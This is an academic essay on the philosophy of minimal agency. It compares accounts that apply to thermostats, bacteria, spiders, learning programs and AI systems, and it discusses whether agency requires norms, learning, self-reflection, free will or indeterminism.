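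Their treatment of thermostats is confusing. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but in engineering, bang-bang control means switching between fully on and fully off, so these are usually two names for one device. They may mean that a thermostat with a gap between its switching points has some memory, like the one that behaves differently at 20 degrees depending on whether the heater was already running. Even so, a thermostat without the gap doesn't fit their definition of Class I, because it turns the heater on at both 12 and 15 degrees, so nobody could work out the temperature from knowing that the heater is on. They also say that a Class II transformation can include this kind of threshold.

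The simulated thermostat works as a timer, because its switch follows a regular wave and turns on and off at fixed intervals whatever the temperature. The simulation therefore can't show that a device that responds to temperature belongs to Class I.

None of this would make an ordinary thermostat an agent, because Class II systems do not meet the requirement either. The line between Class II and Class III is a more serious problem, because it is often unclear whether a rule has changed or only a state. Kagan and colleagues say that a memristor's rule is fixed although its resistance changes, because the law that governs the resistance stays the same. But the law $\mathcal{G}$ also stays the same in their Class III systems. If we count the current transformation as part of the system's state, as they do, a Class III system follows a fixed rule too. This is an instance of the problem Abel and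 colleagues raised about adaptation, that the answer depends on what we decide to call the rule.

A thermostat that learned when people usually come home, and changed its settings accordingly, would also be hard to exclude as a minimal agent. Kagan and colleagues say that even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold belongs to Class I. But under their equations, it belongs to Class III if the adjustments depend on its earlier outputs.

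### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Many people would rule out the thermostat for a simpler reason, that it isn't alive. In the best-known account of minimal agency in this tradition, *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold that an agent must be an individual, be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms.

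To be an individual, a system has to distinguish itself from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a workplace, but we group them only because it suits our interests. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces its own membrane and replaces its own parts. This also helps with the boundary problem for measures of self-influence, because the cell's chemistry favours one choice of boundary.

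The condition that the agent be the active source is called interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues consider explaining it by energy, so that an agent is whatever powers its own movements, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also consider statistical measures of the kind that Seth developed. These would have trouble telling a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since gravity dominates both descents and the only difference is in a moment at the start. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with the world. Write $S$ for the state of the agent, $E$ for the state of the environment, and $Q$ for the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

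$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third describes a period $T$ in which the agent's state changes some of the conditions, $p$. While the diver stands on the cliff, she and the ground push against each other. When she jumps, her muscles replace those conditions with the conditions of free fall, and after that gravity can bring her down.

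Norms bring in the possibility of failure. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, but an animal can fail to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the norm must come from the system and not from an observer who thinks that it ought to do better. They apply the three conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
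| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A kitten kept warm by its mother benefits from the warmth, and its own body determines that the warmth is good for it. But the kitten isn't acting, because its mother regulates the temperature. A thermostat closes a circuit and so changes how the room will affect it from then on, which means it may well meet the condition of asymmetry. But it isn't an individual in the required sense, because a factory made its parts, and it has no norms of its own, because its owner chose the temperature.

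### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it facing in a more or less random direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so runs in good directions last longer than runs in bad ones. As a result, it moves towards sugar on average, even though it can't steer.

To do this, the cell has to compare the present concentration with the concentration a moment ago. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 by suddenly mixing bacteria into a solution with a different but uniform concentration of an attractive chemical. The bacteria swam smoothly for a while after an increase and tumbled more after a decrease. Since the solution had no gradient, they were responding to the change in concentration over time.

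The memory that makes this possible is chemical. Receptors in the membrane control the enzyme CheA, which activates a small protein, CheY. Active CheY travels to the motors that turn the flagella and makes a tumble more likely. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so the run continues. Other enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity. When the concentration falls, the cell removes tags. Adding and removing tags takes longer than binding, so the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier.

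A simplified model makes the logic clear. Let $c$ be the present concentration on some suitable scale, and $m$ the level of methylation on the same scale. Suppose that the tendency to tumble rises above its usual level by $m - c$, and that the tags catch up at a rate $k$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k(c - m)$$

Suppose two bacteria are both at a concentration of 5. One has just come from a concentration of 3, so its $m$ is still near 3, its $m - c$ is about $-2$, and it keeps swimming. The other has just come from 7, so its $m - c$ is about 2 and it soon tumbles. If both stay at 5, their $m$ will approach 5 and they will go back to tumbling at the usual rate.

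The two cells behave differently in the same surroundings because their present states differ, which is self-influence under the minimal definition. The level of methylation also has its effect because of what it indicates. Bacteria whose tags came and went at random would have wandered without finding food and left fewer descendants. The bacterium therefore qualifies if evolution can supply meaning, but not if only learning can. The bacterium also seems to meet Kagan and colleagues' requirement, because the receptors' own activity changes how strongly they will respond next.

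Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent on different grounds. It makes and repairs itself, moves under its own power, and regulates its movement in a way that keeps its metabolism going. They specify that they mean chemotaxis (movement in response to chemicals) that depends on metabolism. This matters because much of the machinery for chemotaxis works without that link. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use, and that mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swim towards it. If chemotaxis were never sensitive to the cell's needs, the cell would in effect be carrying a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues make this point in a footnote, saying that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's current state is an outside constraint on the agent. Since the state of the cell's metabolism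 does alter its response, the bacterium probably still counts as an agent by this standard, though less clearly than the table suggests.

We can easily credit a bacterium with more than it has. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, we observe a gradient in space, while the bacterium registers only that the intensity of something is rising or falling as its flagella turn. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) discusses a film of an immune cell that appears to chase a bacterium. It says that seeing a pursuit there feels "dangerously anthropomorphic", but asks why we should accept purposes in ourselves and refuse to consider them in simpler organisms. The philosopher Fermín Fulda thinks that we are too quick to assume that agency requires cognition, an assumption that forces us to treat bacteria as either mere machines or thinkers. He argues that their behaviour is too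 adaptive for machines, but that they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have. On his view, agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities that surroundings offer to a creature of a certain kind, and a bacterium can do this without thinking.

### Does an agent need something at stake?

The case for restricting agency to living things, or to things organised like them, rests on norms. An organism's chemical processes depend on one another and would run down if they were separated. It has to keep taking in matter and energy, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, whatever anyone else thinks. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, wrote that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A thermostat's strip and wires stay intact whether the room is at 10 degrees or 20, so a cold room is bad for the people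 who live in it but not for the thermostat.

Self-maintenance alone can't be enough for agency. A candle flame's heat melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat, so each process sustains the next. But a flame does nothing about running out of wax. The full definition in *Defining Agency* therefore also requires the system to change how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. He argues that systems of this kind have their own form of causation, with actions in place of events, norms in place of laws, and goals in place of equilibria.

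One reply is that norms can come from a system's history. Butlin contrasts living things with glaciers, which interact with their surroundings but can't do so correctly or incorrectly. In his view, an agent's activity can be correct or incorrect because of a history of learning or selection. A bird that pecks at a plastic bead has made a mistake because it learned to peck by being rewarded with food. A system that doesn't maintain itself, such as a trained machine, could also have such a history. But the history isn't sufficient for agency, since evolution gave the heart a function and the heart isn't an agent.

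These two views of norms disagree about a bacterium that, like Swampman, came into being by chance, because it would need sugar immediately but have no history. The self-maintenance view gives the more natural answer, but the historical view better accounts for behaviour that has little to do with survival. For example, past rewards can explain why a bird prefers one of two equally nourishing foods when its present needs can't.

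Another reply, from Barandiaran and colleagues, is that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The interdependent processes in their definition could be patterns of brain activity, social customs, or sensorimotor loops, in which a creature's movements change what it senses and what it senses prompts further movements. Some habits sustain themselves in this way. A man who lights a cigarette whenever he drinks coffee strengthens the link between the two each time, and the habit would fade if he stopped. The habit's survival is what is at stake here, even though the habit may harm him.

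A robot could have habits of this sort without having a metabolism. In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran published simulations of a simple robot whose past movements left traces that made it more likely to repeat them. A trace grew stronger when the robot repeated the pattern and faded when it didn't, so some patterns of behaviour kept themselves going. If such a robot moved in ways that protected its patterns from disturbance, it would meet the 2009 definition. But this may count too many things as having norms. A river also deepens its channel by flowing through it, and the deeper channel keeps the river on the same course. The river doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't regulate anything, but the comparison raises doubts about whether anything is at stake when a self-reinforcing pattern ends. A robot that loses a habit still exists and may form another, whereas a cell that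 fails to maintain itself dies.

Barandiaran and colleagues also say that the threat can be a tension or imbalance rather than a danger to the agent's existence, and that by correcting it the system prevents more serious threats. The condition can then cover the many things people do that have no direct connection with staying alive. But it also becomes harder to test, because almost any feedback device can be said to correct an imbalance, and we then have to decide whether the imbalance is the device's own.

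Some biological accounts of agency put less weight on survival. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) start from the common idea that organisms have a special power over themselves. But they explain agency through hierarchical structure and control, and relate both to goal-directedness. Such an account doesn't settle in advance whether machines can be agents.

### Primitive agency

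In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (2009) also looks for agency in behaviour far simpler than intentional human action. For him, primitive agency is behaviour of the whole organism rather than a process in one of its parts, and he doesn't ask whether the organism is defending its own existence. A paramecium, a single-celled creature covered in tiny hairs, acts when it beats them together to swim, but not when it digests food. It can act in this sense without representing its surroundings. Burge's natural norms are standards that apply to an organism because of the kind of thing it is, whether or not anybody recognises them.

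Requiring that behaviour belong to the whole organism is a natural way to separate the bacterium from the heart, and it excludes the thermostat, which isn't an organism. It is harder to say when behaviour belongs to the whole organism. Burge says it does when it issues from the organism's central behavioural capacities. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) considers whether "central" might refer to a cell's nucleus or to a central nervous system. Either would give biologists something to look for, but a paramecium has no nervous system, and a bacterium has neither. Pollon concludes that Burge's account is trivial because no evidence could refute it.

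"Trivial" may be too harsh, because a distinction between what a whole does and what its parts do can be useful before anyone has a test for it. Barandiaran and colleagues rely on something similar when they exclude a fixed subsystem. But a lower boundary for agency needs a test. Pollon proposes that the simplest agents are organisms that move towards the place that is best for them overall, given several features of their surroundings that often compete. One of his cases is *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that needs light but can be harmed by very strong light. He argues against the popular idea that the simplest behaviour responds to a single feature, such as light or sugar.

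Pollon's proposal excludes a thermostat, whether or not it is alive, because it responds to only one feature. Investigators can apply the proposal by varying two features at once and checking whether an organism balances one against the other. The scarlet gilia's change of colour wouldn't qualify, because the proposal concerns movement. A plant that bends towards the light while its roots grow towards water is a harder case, because it responds to competing needs but grows into a new position instead of going there.

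### Can agency do without a sharp boundary?

Each requirement so far has an unwelcome result. Requiring learning excludes the hatchling turtle, requiring changing rules admits an electrical component, and requiring self-maintenance makes it doubtful whether a machine could ever act. One response is to stop looking for a single feature that separates agents from everything else.

Barzegar and colleagues come close to this in their minimalist account of agency in physics, which defines an agent as a system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They criticise the 2009 conditions for still depending on notions such as action and norms, which they think a fully naturalistic account should explain rather than assume. At minimum, they require a system to sort the information it receives into categories. More complex agents have feedback among their internal models,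 then the ability to respond based on stored patterns, and finally the ability to simulate what might happen next. A thermostat that sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough" seems to belong at the bottom of this scale.

Much smaller things might also count as agents. Barzegar and colleagues say that a system without parts can't be an agent, because it has no structure to organise information, but that a system of four electrons could have enough. An atom may count if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing. They accept a kind of threshold between simple and complex systems, above which agency comes in degrees, but the location of the threshold depends on the theory we use to describe the systems.

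It is unclear what it would mean for four electrons to use a model. If it means only that the arrangement of the electrons affects how they interact with whatever comes next, then the stone also uses the scratches that collect rain. If it means that the arrangement has its effect because of what it represents, then Barzegar and colleagues need something like learning, as in Dretske's account, or survival, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's, and four electrons have neither. Their low threshold therefore seems to result more from a very broad use of "model" than from a discovery about electrons.

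Chai and Railton give up the single scale as well as the sharp boundary. They describe an agent by its profile, which records how far it has each of seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals or values and using its resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: attaching expected values to the behaviours available to it.
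4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other capacities without outside control.

A nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch starts one of a fixed set of responses when something stimulates it. Chai and Railton call this the most basic form of agency and add that we don't think such things have much agency. An ordinary thermostat belongs in the same group. A sponge larva searching for a reef ranks higher as an agent, although it has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan. Chai and Railton compare it with a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering at random, periodically starts up to check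 the dust, and turns itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny either one some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind.

Unlike a single ranking, the profile lets us say that the vacuum cleaner is better able to learn a map and the larva is more independent of anyone else's purposes, without deciding which is the greater agent. It also fits evolution better than a sharp boundary does. The first agents must have come from components that weren't agents, and Chai and Railton argue that even very limited agency would have helped a creature survive and reproduce, which would have allowed more capable agents to evolve.

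But a profile doesn't show how little is too little for agency. Chai and Railton say the seven capacities form a connected kind because together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varying circumstances. This suggests a rough boundary where the capacities begin to work together. A camera that detects a face has some capacity for representation but doesn't use it to pursue anything, while the vacuum cleaner's map helps it cover the floor. The boundary would be vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain, but there would still be clear cases on both sides.

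Self-maintenance isn't one of the seven capacities, which is partly why the vacuum cleaner scores so well. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that a better map or a longer plan would bring it no closer to agency, because its goals aren't its own. Chai and Railton allow for agents whose goals come from outside, and could treat having something at stake as an eighth dimension instead of a requirement for agency. The larva would score high on that dimension because it dies if it settles in the wrong place on the reef. The vacuum cleaner would score almost nothing, since missing the dust under the sofa leaves only the people in the house worse off.

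## Can there be agency without free will or self-reflection?

A sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef is arguably an agent, but hardly anyone would say that it has free will or reflects on its own motives. The minimal definition allows for this because it does not require that the system could have acted otherwise.

A fully deterministic system can have self-influence, which requires that different states of the system lead to different results in the same environment. In a deterministic world, the state of things at one time and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. A system's future is open if the same state could lead to more than one result in the same environment. A system can have either self-influence or an open future without the other. A lamp that switches on or off at every press has self-influence, even though its present state and the button determine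 its next state. A device that showed a new random digit every second, regardless of what it had shown before, would have an open future but no self-influence.

### The spider and the strings

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known example of simple agency in 1978. He compared a spider walking along the ground with the same spider when a boy pulls strings tied to its legs, making them move in the same pattern and carry it to the same place. The spider moves its own legs only in the first case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action explains that the walking spider directly controls its legs and that their movements have a purpose for it.

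Frankfurt uses the example of the spider against the view that intention is what makes something an action. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. The contrast between acting and undergoing is the same in the lives of spiders as in human lives. Spiders don't form intentions or deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in their lives, and therefore can't explain it in ours either. According to *Mind and Reality*, Frankfurt's alternative is that action is behaviour "whose course is under the guidance of an agent".

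*Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* objects that some spiders may have intentions, and gives the example of *Portia labiata*, a spider from the Philippines that stalks other spiders. It also quotes a philosopher who thinks that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions, but that many animals without such intentions still have flexible control over what they do. A defender of the standard theory could also deny that the contrast is the same in humans and spiders, because humans may have intentional agency as well as the simpler kind they share with spiders. That would block Frankfurt's conclusion about humans, but the spider would still be an agent.

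The two conditions of the minimal definition fit the example well. Frightening the walking spider will change how its legs move, but if the boy is pulling hard enough, frightening the spider will make no difference to where its legs go. This contrast doesn't depend on whether the walking spider could have stayed where it was if everything inside and around it had been exactly the same.

### Acting without caring about one's motives

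Frankfurt's other example, from 1971, is a creature that can think but doesn't assess its own motives. People sometimes have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move him to act. He calls this a second-order volition and thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

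Frankfurt describes two addicts with the same physical addiction, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. The other may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this second addict a wanton. Very young children and all non-human animals that have desires are also wantons.

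The wanton can be intelligent and patient enough to work out where to get the drug, compare several ways of paying for it, and wait until the dealer is alone. But he never asks whether he wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt calls wantons agents but denies that they are persons. Calling them agents seems right, since they can plan and carry out a purchase. If he is right, there can be agency without self-reflection, even in a creature that reasons well.

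The wanton also lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, which is the freedom to have the will one wants. A dog may be free to run wherever it likes, but it has no preference about what its will should be. This account differs from the idea that free will requires an open future. On Roderick Chisholm's theory, a free agent starts a chain of events that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt complains that this theory gives us no reason to deny a rabbit the same power when it moves its leg. So whether animals are agents without free will depends partly on which account of free will is correct. On Frankfurt's account, free will requires self-reflection, and animals have neither.

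### Agency as one part of free will

Christian List's account doesn't require self-reflection at all. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
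3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and similar states are what make the difference to its actions.

List explains the third condition with the example of a committee vote. His intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to whether he raises his arm, because he would not raise it without the intention and would still raise it with the intention in similar circumstances. The exact physical state is too specific to make this difference, as in Potter and Mitchell's example of a neuron with five inputs.

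List argues that any system that meets the first of his three conditions for free will, intentional agency, also meets the second, having alternatives. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another, that she compared them in the light of her preferences, and that she chose on that basis. The explanation would not work without the assumption that she had options. If he is right, every intentional agent has alternatives in some sense, and this kind of agency is harder to separate from free will than his list of conditions suggests.

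The argument concerns beliefs and desires, so it doesn't apply to every minimal agent. We can explain why a bacterium keeps swimming by citing the current sugar concentration and the bacterium's chemical record of the concentration a moment earlier, without supposing that it compared swimming with tumbling.

The alternatives List has in mind are also compatible with determinism. Suppose a system has four detailed states, and state 1 always leads to state 3, while state 2 always leads to state 4. The system is deterministic at this level, but if we describe it more broadly, so that states 1 and 2 both count as "undecided", state 3 as "goes left" and state 4 as "goes right", an undecided system can go either way. List holds that the possibilities that matter for choice are those at the level where we describe the system as an agent.

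Many things are open in this sense. A coin described only as having been tossed may land heads or tails, even if the exact force of the toss determines which. List doesn't have to say that the coin has free will, because it isn't an intentional agent, but then his account separates the free from the unfree mainly by whether they are agents. Someone who thinks a real choice requires more than one outcome to be actually possible will say that the broader description omits the facts that determine the outcome. List would answer that we can't give up the broader description of people without giving up most of what we can explain about them.

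List concludes that free will in AI is much less far-fetched than it may seem. He thinks we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls the result. Neither deterministic software nor predictable behaviour would rule this out. For example, List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, because he always does, but he still chooses it.

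The 2024 version of *Can AI systems have free will?* sets a stricter test, under which seeing the system in this way must be indispensable. A chess computer fails because we can describe it, without mentioning choice, as a machine that goes from each position to one fixed next position. A thermostat fails for the same reason. Both might still count as rudimentary agents, so the stricter test leaves more room for agency without free will. The later version's looser wording makes it less clear how to classify such machines.

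### Must an agent settle what was open?

Some philosophers think that agency itself, and not only free will, is impossible in a deterministic world. Helen Steward defended this view at length in 2012. Her argument concerns animals as well as people, and its main steps are roughly these:

1. If determinism is true, earlier events settled long ago how every animal would move.
2. When an animal moves itself, the animal settles, at that time, how its body will move.
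3. Nothing can settle what is already settled.
4. So if determinism is true, no animal ever moves itself.

Steward thinks it obvious that some animals do move themselves, and concludes that determinism is false.

Frankfurt's two spiders, one walking and one moved by strings, are a good test of Steward's argument. In a deterministic world, earlier events settled the movements of both before either hatched. By Steward's argument, neither spider acts, and the walking spider's steps are no more its own than those of the spider on strings. Yet the two still plainly differ, because fright would change the walking spider's steps but not the other's. Steward can accept this and call it a difference between two mechanisms, one of which runs through the spider's nerves. On her view, we call the walking spider's movements its own because we assume that they were up to the spider when it made them.

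The argument depends on what it means to settle something. A tennis umpire settles whether a ball was out by calling it, even if someone who knew her eyesight and angle could have predicted the call. In this weaker sense, the walking spider settles where its legs go, because that depends on the state it is in. In a stronger sense, something settles a question only if the question was open until that moment. The third premise needs the stronger sense. But the second premise is so convincing because of what we see when we watch animals, and that supports only the weaker sense. We can see that a spider's steps depend on the spider, but not that they were still open just before it took them.

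This is a compatibilist reply, meaning that it treats determinism as no threat. List mentions a recent survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists about free will. Such philosophers have even less reason to think that determinism rules out simple agency. Steward would answer that, on this view, causes still only pass through the animal, and it is not the source of anything. But her own view has a serious drawback, because if physicists established determinism, we would have to conclude that no spider had ever walked anywhere. Evidence of chance in physics would not be enough to avoid that conclusion, since the chance would have to leave open whether a particular leg moves at a particular moment.

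Maria Alvarez ties agency to the power to refrain. Acid has the power to dissolve zinc, but it can't refrain from doing so when the two meet in the right conditions. A person who can raise her arm can also leave it where it is. Alvarez's account concerns human agency and need not cover spiders, but applying it to them raises the same ambiguity. A hungry spider feels its web shake and runs towards the fly. It would have stayed put if it had just eaten, or if the shaking had been too violent for a fly. That is a power to refrain of a sort, and a spider can have it even if its behaviour is determined. But if the power requires that the same spider, in the same state, might have stayed put, then watching spiders can't show that they have it.

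Alvarez also rejects a famous case that seems to separate action from the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) used it to deny that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. As *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells it, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his involvement. He will step in only if Jones is clearly about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones seems to have acted even though he could not have done anything else.

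Alvarez objects that Black could never have made Jones act. If Black had forced the movement, it would not have been Jones's action, just as the spider was not walking when its legs were pulled. So Jones could have avoided acting, even if he could not have avoided the movement. Ezio Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's 1969 case fails if action is guidance, as Frankfurt himself said in 1978. A driver who lets her car roll downhill, for example, guides it without touching the controls, because she would steer or brake if she needed to. With Black waiting, Jones can't change course in this way, so it is doubtful whether he guides what he does.

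The case also causes trouble for the minimal definition. If Black is part of the environment, Jones will do the same thing whatever he is inclined to do, so his inclination seems to make no difference. Jones is still an agent, however, because self-influence requires only that a system's state make a difference in at least one environment, and his inclinations make a difference in almost every other environment. The definition doesn't settle whether this particular decision was his act. The natural answer is that it was, because his own reasons produced it and Black's plan played no part.

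### Does reflection make the agent?

David Velleman challenges the separation. He thinks that if a person can reject any of the motives that move her, as the unwilling addict does, then being moved by them doesn't amount to taking part in what happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, he looks for a motive that the agent can't disown and that can therefore play the agent's role, and he proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If every agent needed this desire, spiders and wantons would not be agents.

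Alfred Mele replies that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires don't. He also thinks Velleman misdescribes the unwilling addict, who hates his craving and still goes out to buy the drug. On Mele's view, the addict takes part in what he does, but in a defective way. This seems right, since he finds his coat, counts his money and crosses the road, and none of this happens to him as a tremor would. In any case, Velleman is trying to explain human action at its best. Michael Bratman likewise explains what he calls "full-blown agency" by a person's policies about which desires to treat as giving reasons. Such policies help tie a person's life together over time, but a creature without them might still have a simpler kind of agency.

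A human being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and so has to decide on some principle. Christine Korsgaard argues that in doing this a person makes herself into a single agent, whose movements are her own and not the outcome of a struggle among forces inside her. But Korsgaard accepts that other animals act too, guided by instinct instead of principles they have chosen. So in her view, reflection is essential to human agency but not to all agency.

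Fritz McDonald objects that her account, even when applied to human beings, doesn't leave enough room for responsibility for wrong or irrational acts. If a movement is mine only when it comes from principles that unify me, then the worse I act, the less the act seems to be mine. But when someone loses his temper and smashes a plate, we usually think the act is his, however little it fits with the rest of his life.

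Reflection also seems to presuppose a simpler kind of agency, because stepping back from an impulse is itself something a person does. If she had to reflect on her motives before doing anything, she would have to reflect on her motives for reflecting, and so on without end. Frankfurt saw that a series of desires about desires has no theoretical limit. He thought a person could end it by committing herself wholeheartedly to one of these desires, which leaves no further question to ask. This explains how reflection can stop, but reflection can hardly begin unless a person can also do something without reflecting on it first.

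### Does chance make an act more one's own?

Judging by the measure of self-influence, randomness inside a system seems to make its acts less its own. This matters because people worried about determinism might hope that randomness would do the reverse. A memory cell that always holds its bit has one bit of self-influence. If a random fault flips the bit one time in ten, self-influence falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the fault flips it half the time, self-influence is zero. The noise adds possible futures, but the system's own state has less influence on which one occurs.

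For Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, an agent has to model the world, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably take the best one. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth $-10$ to her, and the exercise is worth $+5$. The expected value of walking is

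$$0.8 \times (5 - 10) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3$$

Suppose that the bus is worth 0. If she chooses by comparing the two, she takes the bus. If she chooses by tossing a coin, she gets $-1.5$ on average, and the comparison was a waste of time. Adlam and her co-authors allow some randomness in how an agent selects its actions, and hold that agency is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. They rule out only entirely random selection, because it would be of no use to the agent.

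Their main result is that a purely quantum system could not, in general, compare two possible actions. To do so, an agent has to copy its model of the world and try one action in each copy, but quantum theory forbids copying an unknown quantum state. This is a difficulty for anyone who looks for agency in quantum physics, the usual place to look for real chance. The result applies to a richer kind of agency than the minimal one, since a system that doesn't compare options, like the bacterium, would not need to copy a model.

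Hans Briegel and Thomas Müller argued in 2015 that a system that works partly by chance can be an agent. Räz's *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (2016) describes the learning program they used. Its memory is a network of fragments of past experience. An input activates one fragment, which activates another with a certain probability, and so on until the program reaches an output. These probabilities change when the program succeeds.

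In one of its tasks, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right. The program has to block the attack by moving the same way, but at first it has no information about what the arrows mean. In a simplified version, the left arrow has a link to each move. Both links start with a weight of 1, and each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the link the program used. The probability of each move is its link's share of the total weight. The first time a left arrow appears, the program goes left with probability 1/2. After eight successes the weights are 9 and 1, so it goes left with probability 9/10.

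Briegel and Müller claim that the program can be an agent because the memory that produces its output comes from its own history of learning. Räz similarly says that an agent must own the mechanism that leads to its acts. At the start, the designers and chance determine everything about the program, but its behaviour later depends more and more on what has happened to it. Räz infers that nothing can be an agent without learning, and accepts that a newborn baby isn't one. Requiring learning is too strict for minimal agency, for the same reason that it was too strict to exclude a hatchling turtle heading for the sea.

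In this example, learning makes the output the program's own, and chance plays a different part. The first move is random and doesn't depend on the program's past, while later moves are almost certain because of what the program has learned. If two copies with the same history see the same arrow and one goes the wrong way, their history doesn't explain the difference. Randomness is useful because it leads the program to try moves it might otherwise miss. But Räz points out that the program can also run in a deterministic world, where a rule whose results only look random could do the same job, as it usually does when a language model samples its next word.

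### What starts an act?

Philosophers widely agree that an agent initiates what it does. Defenders of the standard theory say that an agent initiates a movement when its desires or intentions cause that movement. Others hold that an agent can start something for no reason and with no prior intention. Both sides face a regress. A muscle contracts because of signals from motor neurons, which fire because of activity in the motor cortex, which has causes of its own. The chain eventually leads outside the body, and if we stop it by supposing an inner self that gives the orders, we have to ask what makes the inner self act.

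Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to stop the regress without appealing to chance. They think that no chain of causes on a single level can have a definite starting point, and propose a system with two levels, each with its own law. Leaving out the environment, we can write their model as

$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, \text{error}_t), \qquad c_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)$$

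Here $x$ is the detailed physical state, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. On the upper level, $c$ specifies an equation that the system should satisfy, and $w$ is everything else that affects how $c$ changes. The error is how far the system currently is from satisfying the equation, and the lower level acts to reduce it.

A small example shows how this is supposed to start an act. One operation multiplies a number by $a$ and another adds $b$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. Suppose the equation requires both orders of the operations to give the same result. For any number $d$, adding first gives $3(d + 2)$, or $3d + 6$, and multiplying first gives $3d + 2$, so the error is 4. The lower level might remove this error by lowering $a$ to 1, and the system would then come to rest. Now the upper level changes the equation, so that adding and then multiplying must give the same result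 as multiplying alone. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the two results are $d + 2$ and $d$. The error is now 2, so the lower level starts to change again, although nothing outside the system has prompted it.

Ohmura and colleagues identify the upper law $P$ with the "I" that starts an act. They also prove that the upper level would have no effect of its own if it only summarised the lower one, because we could then replace every mention of it in the lower law with the physical facts it summarises. The upper level is more than a summary because $c$ can change while $x$ stays the same.

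However, a real system has to store $c$ somewhere, in a pattern of neural activity or a computer's memory. If we count that storage as part of the physical state, one combined law covers everything, and the upper level's independence looks like a result of how we divided up the variables. Ohmura and colleagues accept that such a system breaks no physical laws. The regress doesn't end either, because $P$ works on earlier values of $c$ and $w$, which have their own causes. The model does give a principled reason to say that an act began when the system's own rule gave it a new goal.

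A heating system with a timer has a partly similar structure. The system is at rest until the timer changes the target temperature at seven in the morning and the boiler starts. The timer can't build new equations from old parts, as the model can, but it shows that an internal start isn't enough for agency. The system also needs goals that mean something to it, and Ohmura and colleagues concede that it is "not yet fully clear" how those could arise from within. They distinguish four levels of agency, in which a system pursues a goal, switches between goals, generates new ones, or determines itself in the way their model describes. They say that people debating free will usually assume the fourth level. This ordering allows a system on the first level to be an agent with no free will.

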